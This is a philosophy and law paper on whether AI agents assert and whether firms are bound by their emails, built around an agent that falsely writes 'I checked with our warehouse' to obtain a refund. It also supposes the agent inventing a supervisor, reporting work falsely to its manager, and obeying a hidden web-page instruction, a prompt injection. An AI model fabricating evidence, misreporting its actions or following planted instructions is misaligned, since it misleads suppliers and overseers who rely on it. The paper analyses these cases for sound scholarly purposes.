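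Suppose the firm's agent has belief-like states. When it produced the email, it may have represented the warehouse check as done, represented it as not done, or had no representation of whether it was done. A condition that requires only the capacity for such states is met in all three cases. But for the email to *express* a belief, even insincerely, something has to make the sentence a sign of what the speaker believes.

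According to Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, a person's claim is evidence that they believe it because people don't generally risk the consequences of a false claim unless they believe it. This explanation applies to an AI agent only if the agent also has something to lose.

### Taking on a commitment

C. S. Peirce took the affidavit as his model of assertion. Someone who swears an affidavit goes before a notary and deliberately makes himself liable to a penalty if his statement is untrue. Peirce thought everyday assertion differs only in that the penalty is vaguer, usually some damage to the speaker's reputation for telling the truth. Shapiro calls this a *liability account*, on which a speaker asserts something by saying it in a way that deliberately exposes her to bad consequences if it proves false. But someone who accepts a bet also stands to lose if he is wrong, so Peirce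 added that an asserter intends to give others a reason to believe her.

It isn't obvious that the agent has a reputation to lose, and nothing suggests that it deliberately staked one. The firm clearly does have a reputation to lose, because a clerk who learns that nobody looked at the pallets will trust its next complaint less. The declaration on the insurer's claim form is even closer to Peirce's affidavit, and any penalty for that would also fall on the firm.

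Shapiro prefers an account that he finds in Robert Brandom, because liability alone doesn't explain why people who assert things owe others their reasons. A detective who says "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" has made himself liable, but if someone asks for his evidence he can reply "Just wait and you'll see." On Brandom's account, asserting something changes what the speaker and her hearers may do, until she retracts it:

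- If someone appropriately challenges her, she must give some warrant for the claim, neutralise the challenge, or take the claim back.
- If a hearer repeats the claim and someone challenges *him*, he may normally answer that she asserted it, which passes the job of justifying it to her.

The pallet email fits this pattern closely. On Brandom's account, speakers can support a claim by inferring it from other claims, observing it themselves, or deferring to another speaker. "I checked with our warehouse" defers to the warehouse, though the warehouse never reported anything. The clerk may then approve the refund and, when her manager queries it, reply that the firm told her about the damage.

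Suppose she writes back that the driver's delivery note records no damage. Brandom would count this as a challenge, because it is incompatible with the agent's claim and equally entitled to belief. Other philosophers would also count a bare question such as "Who inspected them?" The agent can respond appropriately, for example by explaining that the driver left before anyone unwrapped the pallets, or by withdrawing the complaint. Williams and Bayne treat such behaviour as a serious reason to think that chatbots assert, since chatbots, unlike clocks and recorded messages, defend, explain and retract claims.

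But Brandom's condition is that the speaker *owes* an answer, not just that it is disposed to give one. If the firm switches the agent off on Friday and the clerk's question arrives on Monday, she is still entitled to an answer, and she will expect it from the firm. The same would be true if a human employee had written the email and then left, so the example doesn't prove that the agent had no duty of its own. The clerk could still blame the employee, though, for making up an inspection. It is hard to see what complaint she could have against the agent that isn't about how the firm built or used it.

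Computer scientists have had a notion of machine commitment for decades. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), they first treated it as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later as a social relation between agents. That relation has a formal life cycle, and the theory separates what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. A program can track such commitments, but that doesn't settle the question Brandom's condition raises, which is whether the agent owes anyone anything while a commitment is outstanding.

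### Rules and sanctions

A different approach defines assertion by a rule about when it is correct. Timothy Williamson's rule is that one should assert only what one knows. If this rule applies to the agent, the email was an assertion that broke the rule, because the agent didn't know of any warehouse check. Breaking the rule doesn't show that the email wasn't an assertion, since only someone to whom a rule applies can break it.

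Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that a system doesn't make assertions just by behaving as the rules of assertion require, because assertion is a social practice whose participants can call each other to account. They set two requirements. The system's outputs must have a *descriptive function*, which means roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative, and those who interact with the system must be able to sanction it. Someone might argue that following the rules is enough by extending a comparison from Stone and Stojnić, who point out that computers play chess without intentionally following its rules, yet their moves are still chess moves. Stone and Stojnić use the comparison to explain how a machine's words can have meanings.

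A model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text fails the requirement of a descriptive function, because the function of its outputs is to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn think that models may meet the requirement once developers have fine-tuned them for correctness or for staying faithful to sources. But if a developer rewards an agent for every refund it obtains, whether or not its complaints are true, the function of its emails may be to get refunds. The agent would then be further from meeting this requirement than a chatbot trained to answer questions accurately. One could reply that complaints obtain refunds only because enough of them are true for suppliers to believe them, so the emails would still have a descriptive function, though a fragile one.

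Butlin and Viebahn argue that even the fine-tuned models aren't open to sanction. According to Williams and Bayne, sanction requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Users are tracking its credibility, and it responds, but nobody would say that users punish it or that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, for a loss of credibility to be bad for it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

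A firm that discovers the invented check could, for example, revoke its agent's access to email, though the clerk whom the agent misinformed has no power to do anything like that. An employee would find this humiliating and might lose her job. For the agent, losing access is bad in that it hinders getting the refund, in the same sense that a closed door is bad for a robot vacuum cleaner.

Retraining resembles what happens to the thermometer. It makes similar errors less likely, as punishment is meant to do, but it needn't be bad for the system. It may also come much later, when the developer releases a new model to thousands of customers who don't know about the pallets. If a system had lasting goals of its own that retraining threatened, the case for calling retraining a sanction would be stronger.

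Loss of reputation looks more promising, because that is how suppliers deal with people who mislead them. If agents traded under permanent names, suppliers rated them, and agents with bad ratings got less work, suppliers would be tracking the agents' credibility, and agents trained on the ratings would be sensitive to it. But a bad rating would still have to be bad *for the agent*. At present the clerk is more likely to remember the firm's name than the agent's, and replacing the agent may not restore the firm's reputation.

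A company presumably isn't conscious either, but a supplier can sanction it by refusing it credit, because the company has owners and staff who lose when it loses. The only such people behind the firm's agent are the firm's own, so a sanction that works through them is a sanction on the firm rather than the agent.

### Whether assertion requires cooperation

Almotahari reaches the same negative conclusion about language models from a moral premise. He uses "assertion" narrowly, for speech in which a speaker passes on knowledge by giving her word, and he studies it through successful cases, in which speaker and hearer cooperate. A cooperative speaker has what he calls *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and to act accordingly.

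You owe discursive respect to anyone who shows it to you, because benefiting from it without returning it is taking advantage. If you walk away while a person is in the middle of a sentence, you owe her an apology or an explanation, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still generating its reply. Almotahari argues that the chatbot therefore has no discursive respect for you, since otherwise you would owe it some, and that present-day language models can't be cooperative speakers. It follows that they can't assert, because asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful assertions do, and this requires the ability to cooperate.

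Liars have the ability and misuse it, so they aren't counterexamples to this. Freiman and Miller had argued that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer makes it, because passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari doesn't deny that people learn things from machines, but replies that they learn from them in a different way. If you discover that a speaker didn't care whether you got the right information, her word no longer gives you a reason to believe her, and you need separate evidence that she is reliable.

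The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a system to what the system is like. We might owe it nothing because it takes no account of our goals, or because nothing we do can harm it. A system that can't suffer from rudeness could still reliably work out what its reader needed to know and get it right for her. Almotahari would deny that this was discursive respect, because creating an obligation is part of what makes something respect. But Almotahari would then need to show that assertion depends on respect in this full sense, and not just on a disposition to get things right for the hearer.

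His test also gives a less clear result for email than for a chatbot. A clerk who deletes a customer's complaint unread should explain why, even if software wrote the complaint, but she owes that explanation to the firm.

### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think that there is a strong case both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. In favour, they point out that some outputs have the function of informing people, that chatbots seem to switch between asserting, asking, warning and pretending, and that they defend and retract claims much as people do. The objections are that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, and the right relation to the norms of assertion. This is a dilemma because it is unsatisfying to dismiss the appearance of assertion and hard to answer all the objections. Cappelen and Dever suggest that current theories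 of assertion are too centred on humans. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced a revised theory and shown that it is better.

They propose that chatbots are *proto-asserters*. When a parent asks a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", she is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may have only a partial grasp of the words, of other minds and of her obligations to her listeners. On this view, learning to assert is like learning to walk, in that children do it haltingly at first. Chatbots also have some of the relevant abilities in part, though in a different mixture from toddlers. The self-calibrating thermometer has too few of these abilities to count as a proto-asserter.

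Green and Michel had earlier doubted that anything could be a speech act "in part, or to some degree". Their objection seems wrong about understanding, which comes in degrees, and perhaps about belief, which may too. But it seems right about whether the clerk may demand evidence from someone. Either she may or she may not, and a partial commitment to the truth would be of little use to her. Proto-assertion is a reasonable description of what the agent can do, but it doesn't settle who owes the clerk evidence.

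### What acting in the world adds

Most of these arguments concern chatbots, and they apply differently to an agent because it can use tools. The agent could have queried the warehouse's records. "I checked" would then have been a claim about an event in the system's own history, which someone could use a log to confirm or refute. Tools also connect an agent's sentences more closely to their subject matter, which helps answer the objection that a system trained on text can't understand what its words are about.

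Stone and Stojnić doubt that such additions bring a system nearer to communicative intentions. They write that retrieved documents and other "agentic" processing constrain what a model generates but don't make it better at recognising what a user needs to know. This is plausible for documents that a program adds to the prompt, but less so for an agent that receives the reply "Which consignment?" and answers with the number. Williams and Bayne suggest that proto-assertion may need only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs, and the agent's answer would be an instance of such sensitivity.

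Records matter for commitments because a commitment lasts until the speaker fulfils or withdraws it. An agent with no memory of the email would read it on Monday as if someone else had written it. With a memory or an outbox, the agent can keep its later messages consistent with the complaint and retract it if the warehouse reports no damage. But an agent that has a record may still not use it properly. *Empty Commitments* cites work on agents whose written reports don't match the logs of their own actions.

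The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a common complaint about machine text. It holds that an assertion stakes the speaker's reputation and leaves her open to questions, and that text from language models does neither. That fairly describes a generated article that someone posts and forgets, but the clerk can question the agent and it will reply. Still, if she asks who inspected the pallets and it invents a supervisor, its reply is an answer only in form, because she was asking for the grounds for the first email and there were none.

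Acting in the world thus brings an agent closer to the conditions that concern abilities, such as planning, representing facts and responding to challenges. It does much less for the conditions that concern having something to lose. Applied to the claim that someone checked with the warehouse, the accounts give these results:

| What assertion requires | The agent | The firm, as principal |
|---|---|---|
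| Intending the hearer to believe, openly (Grice, Strawson) | Perhaps something like an intention that she believe it; little evidence of the rest | Nobody there intended to tell her this |
| Ability to believe or disbelieve the claim | Partly, if belief-like states are enough | Yes, though nobody there believed it |
| Deliberately risking a penalty if wrong (Peirce) | No clear sign of it | Bears the risk; whether deliberately depends on what it authorised |
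| Owing reasons or a retraction (Brandom) | Can give them, but doubtful that it owes them | The clerk can expect them from the firm |
| Descriptive function and openness to sanction | Function depends on training; probably not open to sanction | Can state facts, and suppliers can sanction it |
| Ability to be a cooperative speaker | No, on Almotahari's argument | Yes, through its people |
| Some of the abilities, to some degree (proto-assertion) | Probably | Its people have them in full |

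## Speaking through an AI agent: assertion on a principal's behalf

The supplier's clerk can expect the firm to stand behind its email, but nobody at the firm meant to tell her about a warehouse check. People and organisations often use spokespersons to assert things they never said themselves. If an AI agent can serve as a spokesperson, or something close to one, the pallet email could be the firm's assertion even though the agent composed it and nobody at the firm had the check in mind.

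Philosophers call acting through someone else *proxy agency*. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. In a *proxy assertion*, a principal asserts something through someone authorized to speak for it.

### How a spokesperson commits her principal

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* starts from an incident in March 2017, when President Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, replied that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial was Obama's even though Lewis produced the words.

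To explain how this is possible, Ludwig uses John Searle's idea of a *status function*, which is a function that something can perform only because people accept it as having that function. A twenty-dollar bill has a status function as money, whereas a gun works because of how it is built. The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook, so players who are missing a piece can use a bottle top, provided they both treat the same one as the rook. A *status role* is a status function that belongs to an agent, such as a judge or a notary, who has to exercise her own agency to fulfil it. A spokesperson has a status role, and the status function of what she says in that role is to commit her principal as if he had made the assertion himself.

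For this to work, the principal has to authorise the spokesperson to speak for him. His intended audience has to understand and accept the practice of using spokespersons, including how principals appoint them, and know that he has authorised this one. The principal then needn't do anything when she speaks, and may be asleep or even dead. Ludwig says that the principal acts by having appointed and instructed her, much as a general acts through his army.

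On this account, "assert" means something slightly different for Obama and Lewis. Obama asserted something *through* Lewis, which is not quite the same as asserting it in person, because another agent came in between. Lewis asserted it *on behalf of* Obama, which means he represented Obama as putting it forward as true rather than doing so himself. He was sincere as long as he believed Obama wanted to say it. Ludwig also mentions a spokesman who denied, on President Nixon's behalf, that anyone had put a certain decision before Nixon. Even if the spokesman thought this was false, Nixon would have been the one lying.

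Firms are more complicated, because Ludwig doesn't think groups are agents in their own right. On his view, a chess club has no belief for its spokesperson to express, so he counts a group as sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in line with what it asserts. Suppose the club's members take separate votes on whether the library is central, free at a convenient time and well equipped. Each member thinks the library fails on one point, but they disagree about which, so a majority votes in its favour on all three. The club can sincerely announce that the library meets all its criteria, though none of its members believes this.

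By this standard, the firm's complaint might be sincere even though nobody there has seen the pallets, as long as the staff treat the damage as settled and, say, order replacements. But a joint commitment is better suited to questions a group can decide for itself, like where to meet, than to whether anyone checked the pallets, which isn't up to the firm. The chess club had at least voted, whereas no procedure at the firm produced the claim about the warehouse. Nobody at the firm knew of the claim, so the firm was not insincere in the way Nixon would have been, but it would be odd to call it sincere.

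### When the recipient doesn't know who is speaking

The firm has done its part as principal by putting its agent in charge of the complaint. The clerk's part is harder because, unless the email discloses it, she doesn't know that the firm has given the job to software, so she can't know that the firm has authorised the software to speak.

Lackey (2017) argues in *Group Assertion* that the audience doesn't have to know or accept that a spokesperson has authority to speak for a group. She imagines a police chief with sole power to choose his department's spokesperson. He appoints a woman, Jane, in a community so sexist that nobody will listen to her. According to Lackey, Jane still speaks for the department because the chief gave her the authority. The townspeople do her an injustice by ignoring her, but they can't stop her statements from being the department's. If they could, a statement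 Jane made years ago might become the department's only once attitudes had changed.

Ludwig replies that this example focuses on too small a group. The chief's power to appoint a spokesperson comes from a legal system that a much larger community sustains by accepting it, and laws remain laws even when some people ignore them.

This reply may also help with the pallet email. The clerk knows that firms write to each other through whoever has access to their accounts, and she seldom asks who that is. If businesses in general accept a message from a firm's account as the firm's, perhaps it doesn't matter that she is wrong about what composed this one. The status function would then belong to the message rather than to its author, and a message, like a banknote, doesn't need intentions to have one. That would avoid another difficulty, since Ludwig reserves status roles for agents that act intentionally,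 and the firm's agent may not act intentionally.

However, businesses probably accept such messages partly because they assume that somebody at the firm has taken responsibility for the contents. If they learned that unsupervised software wrote many of these messages, they might become less willing to accept them. On Ludwig's theory, the emails would then lose some of their power to commit the firms that send them. Businesses could instead hold firms to whatever their software sends, since otherwise they could hardly rely on email. If the message included a line disclosing that the firm's AI agent wrote it, the clerk would know, but she and others in her trade would still have to accept AI agents in that role.

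### The missing intention

Lackey builds her own account on authority. A group can assert something by joint effort, as when tourists stranded on an island spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. More often it uses a spokesperson. In that case, the group asserts a claim that belongs to some domain of topics if and only if the spokesperson:

1. reasonably intends to convey the claim through the content of what she says, writes or signals;
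2. has the authority to convey information in that domain; and
3. acts in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

People can get this authority in many ways, including by contract or tradition. A protester whom nobody appointed can get it by talking to reporters day after day if the other protesters don't object. By the same reasoning, a firm that lets its agent write to suppliers for months has probably given it authority over refunds, regardless of the firm's written policy.

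The agent's lack of intentions matters on this account, but the clerk's ignorance doesn't. If the agent has no intentions, neither it nor anyone else intended to convey that the warehouse had reported damage. Telling the clerk that software wrote the email wouldn't help, because it wouldn't supply the missing intention.

Lackey discusses a similar case in a footnote. Three members of a committee each enter information into an automated system, which combines it and publishes a report of the committee's view. None of them knows what the combined view is. Lackey says the report is not, strictly speaking, the committee's assertion, because nobody intends to convey what is in it. Readers learn from the system rather than from the committee. She adds that if the report were the committee's assertion, the committee could learn something from its own assertion.

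The added argument is hard to reconcile with Lackey's main example. The tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and tells her that its official view, no matter what, is that smoking is safe. A reporter asks her whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and she answers that it doesn't. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has asserted this. But the directors could learn their company's position on disease X from the next day's newspaper, just as the committee could learn its position from its report. Similarly, a client may learn some law from what her lawyer says on her behalf. So the difference must be that the spokesperson intended to convey something and the automated system didn't.

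The firm's agent falls somewhere between the spokesperson and the committee's system. It is software, like the system, but like the spokesperson it had a general brief and made a claim for the firm about something nobody there had considered. Lackey's condition is easier to meet than Grice's, because it doesn't require the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise her intention. The agent comes close to meeting Lackey's condition if it has even something like an intention that the clerk believe the check was done.

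Someone who denies that the agent has any such thing must say that a system misinformed the clerk and that the firm told her nothing. That is hard to accept, since the email supported the firm's own demand for money. One could instead relax Lackey's condition, so that it is enough for somebody in the group to intend the system to convey information of that kind on the group's behalf. The committee's report would then count as the committee's assertion too. This seems reasonable, because an outsider who relied on the report could fairly expect the committee to defend or withdraw it.

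### Words that the principal never chose

Kevin Lewis read out a prepared statement, but a spokesperson who takes questions has to find her own words. Ludwig compares her to a ghostwriter, who knows her principal's views and may express them better than he could. The principal can't have intended each sentence, so only the gist of what she says is his, and the details are hers. In 2015 an interviewer asked Marie Harf of the US State Department how better job opportunities could defeat Islamic State. She began, "Well, I think there's a few stages here." A journalist could report that the administration had a plan in several stages, but not that it had made a claim about what Harf thought.

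A principal can disavow anything that goes beyond the authority he gave. According to Ludwig, he can also disavow details more specific than anything he had in mind. When Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said in April 2017 that Hitler had not used chemical weapons, nobody took the administration to be committed to that claim. A principal may also endorse such remarks afterwards, and Ludwig suggests that in many contexts he does so just by staying silent once he knows about them and has had a chance to object.

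The manager wanted a refund if anything was wrong with the pallets, and hadn't thought about a warehouse check. So the firm could apparently stand by its complaint and disown the claim about the check. But the check was the firm's evidence, and may be why the clerk approved the refund. If the firm could disown it, the firm would benefit from a claim without having made it. Ludwig notes that principals already exploit vagueness about what their spokespersons may say, because it lets them edit the record later. A firm could do this with every email if it gave its agent vague enough instructions.

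Counting the check as part of the gist is more plausible. Someone reporting Harf's remark would leave out "I think" and keep the plan. Similarly, if the clerk told her own manager about the email, she would probably leave out "I checked" and say that the firm's warehouse had found damage.

The word "I" raises a further problem. Ludwig points out that what a proxy's words refer to depends on her own situation. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", reporters would have thought he was talking about himself. An employee who writes "I checked with our warehouse" is likewise talking partly about herself. Although she complains on the firm's behalf, she speaks for herself when she describes what she did that morning. If the agent cannot make assertions of its own, then either nobody is claiming that the check was made, or the firm is claiming that someone on its side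 made it. The clerk would naturally assume the latter.

Suppose the manager reads the email a week later, knows nobody has contacted the warehouse, and does nothing. On Ludwig's view, the firm may well have endorsed the claim by then. Someone at the firm also now knows the claim is false, which nobody there did when the agent sent the email.

### Bad spokespersons and rogue ones

Lackey has a different way of deciding which statements a group can disown. A *bad* spokesperson uses her authority to speak on some matter, but through incompetence or negligence says something the group didn't want her to say. Suppose Philip Morris's spokesperson wasn't paying attention at board meetings and tells reporters that the company agrees that smoking causes emphysema. The company has then asserted this and will have to retract it.

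A *rogue* spokesperson either speaks about something outside her domain, such as the company's favourite film, or doesn't speak as the company's representative, like a whistleblower who uses a press conference to expose her employer. Her statement is then her own, and the company can deny having made it. So two spokespersons could give the same answer at the same press conference, and only one would commit the company. Lackey compares the bad spokesperson's statement to something said while drunk, which the speaker has to take back the next morning. The rogue's statement is more like something said under hypnosis, which the person never asserted.

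By these definitions, the agent that invented the warehouse check looks like a bad spokesperson. The state of the pallets was within its domain, because the manager had asked it to deal with them, and it wrote to the supplier to do what he asked. Lackey defines authority by topic, so it doesn't matter that nobody authorised the agent to make things up. If a spokesperson had authority to make only true statements, no group could ever assert a falsehood through one, and Philip Morris could disown everything its spokesperson said about the safety of smoking.

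An employee who deliberately invents a check to help her firm is neither incompetent nor working against her employer, so neither label fits her well. She still meets Lackey's three conditions, so her statement is the firm's. We therefore don't need to settle whether the agent in the pallet case made a mistake or produced the claim because such claims tend to get refunds. Either way, it was writing for the firm about a matter the firm had given it.

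It is harder to say what "rogue" means for an AI agent. When a human spokesperson goes rogue, her statement becomes her own. If an AI agent can't assert anything in its own voice, a rogue statement from it has no speaker, and the comparison with hypnosis fits better than the one with the whistleblower. This is worse for the recipient, since someone misled by a human rogue can at least demand an explanation from her. It also gives firms a strong motive to call their agents rogue whenever an email embarrasses them.

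Part of the definition carries over easily. If the agent began writing to journalists about the firm's finances, it would have left its domain, and we could tell this from the task the firm gave it, without knowing its motives. The whistleblower is rogue because of her motives, but a similar test for software is whether it produced the message while carrying out the firm's task. Suppose the agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction for AI systems to withdraw all complaints against the supplier, and it withdraws the complaint. The message is on the right topic and comes from the right account, but the agent was following an outsider's instruction, so it seems fair to call that rogue. The invented check is different because it was a means to the refund the manager wanted.

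The clerk can't tell these cases apart by reading her email. That is one reason for the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which a firm can be bound by what its own conduct led an outsider to believe.

### Letters, recordings and ghostwriters

A letter or a voice recording preserves a speech act that somebody has performed. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, call these *recorded* speech acts and point out that nobody thinks the paper a letter is written on is asserting anything. In the pallet case there was no earlier act to record, which counts against the simpler suggestion that an AI agent is only a means of sending messages, like the post, and that the firm speaks through it as people speak through letters.

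Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, likewise distinguishes a medium, such as a telephone, from the source of an original message. He mentions the driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that Google Maps can produce almost instantly. Perhaps no human had ever considered them, so the software must have contributed the content and not just transmitted it. The claim about the warehouse is similar, but unlike the directions, which are based on a map, it has no basis.

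A ghostwriter also composes the content, and readers see only the name of the person she writes for. In this respect, an undisclosed AI agent is more like a ghostwriter than a press secretary. But the person who signs a ghostwritten letter normally reads it first, and adopts its statements by signing. If the manager had read the agent's draft and pressed "send", he would have told the clerk about the check himself, and we wouldn't need a theory of proxies to explain how. The firm's agent is like a ghostwriter who is allowed to send letters on the firm's letterhead without anyone else reading them first. Even if it would be reckless to allow a person to do this, the letters would still be the firm's.

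### Designer or deployer

Nickel was an early defender of the idea that machines can be proxy speakers. In his view, the machine supplies the content and form of a message, while the person or company that deploys it supplies the force that makes the message an assertion or a promise, if anyone does. He gives the example of a father who sends his child to the shop. She may have to choose the brand of flour, but her father is the one who should answer if someone asks why they bought wholewheat.

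Nickel also sees how a principal might abuse this arrangement. A company's automated system might sell airline tickets at the old price because it missed a recent price rise. The company could then argue that the sales didn't reflect its intentions and so don't bind it, which amounts to saying that nobody was responsible for what the system said. He expects law and convention to partly determine on whose behalf a machine speaks.

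Accounts of this kind differ about who the principal is. Green and Michel credit Nickel with the view that machines speak for the engineers who designed them, though Nickel also mentions whoever deploys them. Green and Michel at first describe machines as proxies for their human creators too. But their main example is a police department that deploys "RobotCops", imaginary robots that stop speeding drivers, question them, and decide between a warning and a small fine. The RobotCops speak for the department rather than for whoever built them. Arora allows the principal to be the designer, the deployer or both. Williams and Bayne point out that Arora's account also implies that talking clocks make proxy assertions.

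For the pallet email, the deployer is a much better candidate for the principal than the model's designer. The designer has never heard of this supplier, doesn't want a refund from it, and couldn't tell the clerk who inspected the pallets. Designers do shape how agents behave, including the risks they take, and *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* examines whether an agent making choices about risk stands in for its user or its designer. Designers may also be to blame for systems that make things up. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back*, a blog post from a Berlin research institute about a defamatory statement by an AI agent, suggests that accountability may belong at the level of system design when no human decided what the agent would say. But a manufacturer can be accountable for a faulty product without having asserted anything.

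Green and Michel add a further condition, that a proxy doesn't need the layered intentions Grice described so long as it stays within its principal's existing commitments. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone works out the figure. An official who writes to demand the money puts that commitment into words. On a strict reading, this condition excludes the warehouse check, because none of the firm's commitments implied that anyone had looked at the pallets.

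However, Green and Michel also say that an official who manipulated the figures would have lied on behalf of the state, even though a false tax bill doesn't follow from the tax rate either. They imagine RobotCops built to lie occasionally to drivers who dispute a charge. These verdicts make sense only if the limit concerns the proxy's job more than the truth of what it says. The official's job was to write to taxpayers about what they owed, just as the agent's job was to write to the supplier about the pallets.

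They also require the machine to be fairly sophisticated. A simpler system in their paper, Traffic I, uses cameras to detect speeding and automatically sends fines. They think its letters convey information but doubt that the system asserts anything, because it has no internal representations that function as beliefs or objectives. An agent that can answer the clerk's questions is closer to a RobotCop. Yet a driver who gets a false letter from Traffic I has as good a complaint against the municipality as a driver stopped by a RobotCop. The machine's sophistication affects what it can say for its principal, but seems to matter little to whether the principal has to stand by what it says.

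Williams and Bayne, drawing on Butlin and Viebahn, think that proxy accounts face a dilemma over how sophisticated the proxy is. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, but one who is free to interpret her principal's views is arguably making her own assertions about what the principal believes, so she needs the abilities that any asserter needs. An AI agent that writes its own emails isn't a conduit, so calling it a proxy doesn't avoid the question of whether it can assert.

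Lackey would reject the claim about interpreters, because she thinks that spokespersons assert nothing, however freely they choose their words. A university department chair negotiating over hiring, for example, has to represent the department's view rather than her own. She needn't believe what she says, and if someone challenges it, the department has to answer. If Lackey is right, a proxy can have a great deal of freedom without becoming an asserter. It must still represent its principal's position accurately, and the pallet email failed to do that, whether or not what it said was true.

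Williams and Bayne also say that proxy accounts work, at best, where a deployer has adopted an attitude of "blanket endorsement" towards a system's outputs. The manager would deny having that attitude and say he never approved of made-up claims. But the firm gave its agent an email account so that suppliers would act on what it wrote. The firm can't invite suppliers to rely on the emails and then endorse only those that turn out to be true, because suppliers can't know in advance which those are.

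Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machine outputs can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. They also warn that using AI may lead to people being held responsible for claims they never asserted. The manager faces this risk. He set the task but didn't write or see the email, which went out in the firm's name. The firm is the principal, and the manager's own responsibility depends on what he knew and how carefully he supervised the agent.

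### Whether the firm's commitments and the machine's come apart

Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy model fails for more sophisticated systems. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to her, not to the world at large, to be right. A chatbot's statements seem to create the same kind of obligation, but it is hard to identify anyone who has it.

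Löhr's example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary home assistant that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. She can't reasonably resent Amazon if the device tells her that the sun is shining when it isn't, or if she tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. The manual warned her that the device would take time to learn, and Amazon's engineers neither control its particular outputs nor know the reasons for them. Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but the device isn't defective. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. He thinks we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

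Löhr accepts the proxy model for simpler dealings. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon, and it would be absurd to say Alexa owes her an apology. But he adds that an order like this needn't involve a speech act, since it is much like clicking "order" on a website.

Business mail resembles the chocolate order in that the supplier is dealing with the firm, which is only using the agent to communicate. But the claim about the warehouse isn't much like a click, because the agent gave it as a reason in order to persuade someone, so Löhr's concession doesn't automatically cover it. The question is whether the firm can excuse itself as Amazon can.

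It seems that the firm can't excuse the agent's mistakes by saying that the agent is still learning. Alexa's owner bought a device that learns, on terms that warned her about mistakes, but the clerk agreed to no such terms. The firm chose to use the agent and can't ask its suppliers to be patient while it improves. Lack of control is no excuse either. Lackey points out that someone who hires a mediocre lawyer may end up accepting a settlement she didn't want, but she has still accepted it. The obligation is also directed, as Löhr requires, because the firm owes its explanation to the supplier in particular.

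Even in business mail, an agent may write some sentences that don't fit the account of it as speaking for its principal. It might end an email with "I hope the rain has stopped where you are." Ludwig notes that spokespersons often joke and chat with reporters in their own voice, without representing their principals. If an agent has no voice of its own, then nobody has the hope that the sentence expresses, though this does no harm. A sentence like "I'll look into this personally" would be more awkward. The firm can make sure that someone looks into it, but it can't make the sentence true of the agent in the sense that the clerk would expect.

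The completion report fits Löhr's argument much better. When the agent tells the manager that everything is done, it isn't speaking for the firm, because the manager acts for the firm in this matter and a principal doesn't need a proxy to report to itself. In a larger organisation, the agent might report to the finance department on behalf of the logistics department, but here the manager runs the agent himself. A human assistant making the same report would speak for herself. The model's developer is no more plausible as the speaker than Amazon is when Alexa describes the weather.

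The manager is in much the same position as Alexa's owner, since he chose to rely on a system he knew could be wrong. If the report is false, he may have a complaint about the product. But unless the agent can make assertions of its own, nobody has told him anything, and he can't refer the supplier to anyone when she asks who inspected the pallets.

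## Misrepresentation in law: false statements without a believing speaker

A supplier that has paid a refund it didn't owe will want its money back, whoever was speaking in the email. In court it would probably argue that the claim about the warehouse was a *misrepresentation*, or false representation. In law, a *representation* is a statement or conduct that conveys a fact to someone who may rely on it. Judges have long dealt with false statements that the speaker believed, and with statements by companies, which have no minds of their own, so they have had to decide when a speaker's beliefs matter. Most of the rules below are English, but American law is similar on the main points.

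### What the supplier would have to show

Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, defines an actionable misrepresentation as a false statement by one party, or by that party's agent, that induces another party to enter a contract. A person who made no contract can still claim damages if the statement was fraudulent or, in some circumstances, careless. In each case the claimant must show that she relied on a false representation of fact. To get damages, she must also show a loss.

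The claim "I checked with our warehouse" is about a past event, so it is clearly a statement of fact. Promises and honest opinions generally aren't statements of fact, but in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) the Court of Appeal treated a statement about present intentions as one. A company's directors had borrowed money by saying it was for improvements, when they wanted it to pay off debts. If the firm's agent wrote "we intend to return the pallets by Friday", a court would presumably look at what the firm intended.

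A representation doesn't need words. In 1998 the Spice Girls filmed an advertisement for the scooter manufacturer Aprilia when they knew that one of them planned to leave. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that by turning up together they had represented that they knew of no such plan.

Courts decide what a statement means by asking how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand it. The word "I" in the email is therefore less of a problem than it was for theories of spokespersons. Whoever or whatever "I" refers to, a clerk would reasonably take the sentence to mean that someone acting for the firm had asked the warehouse and got an answer, which is false.

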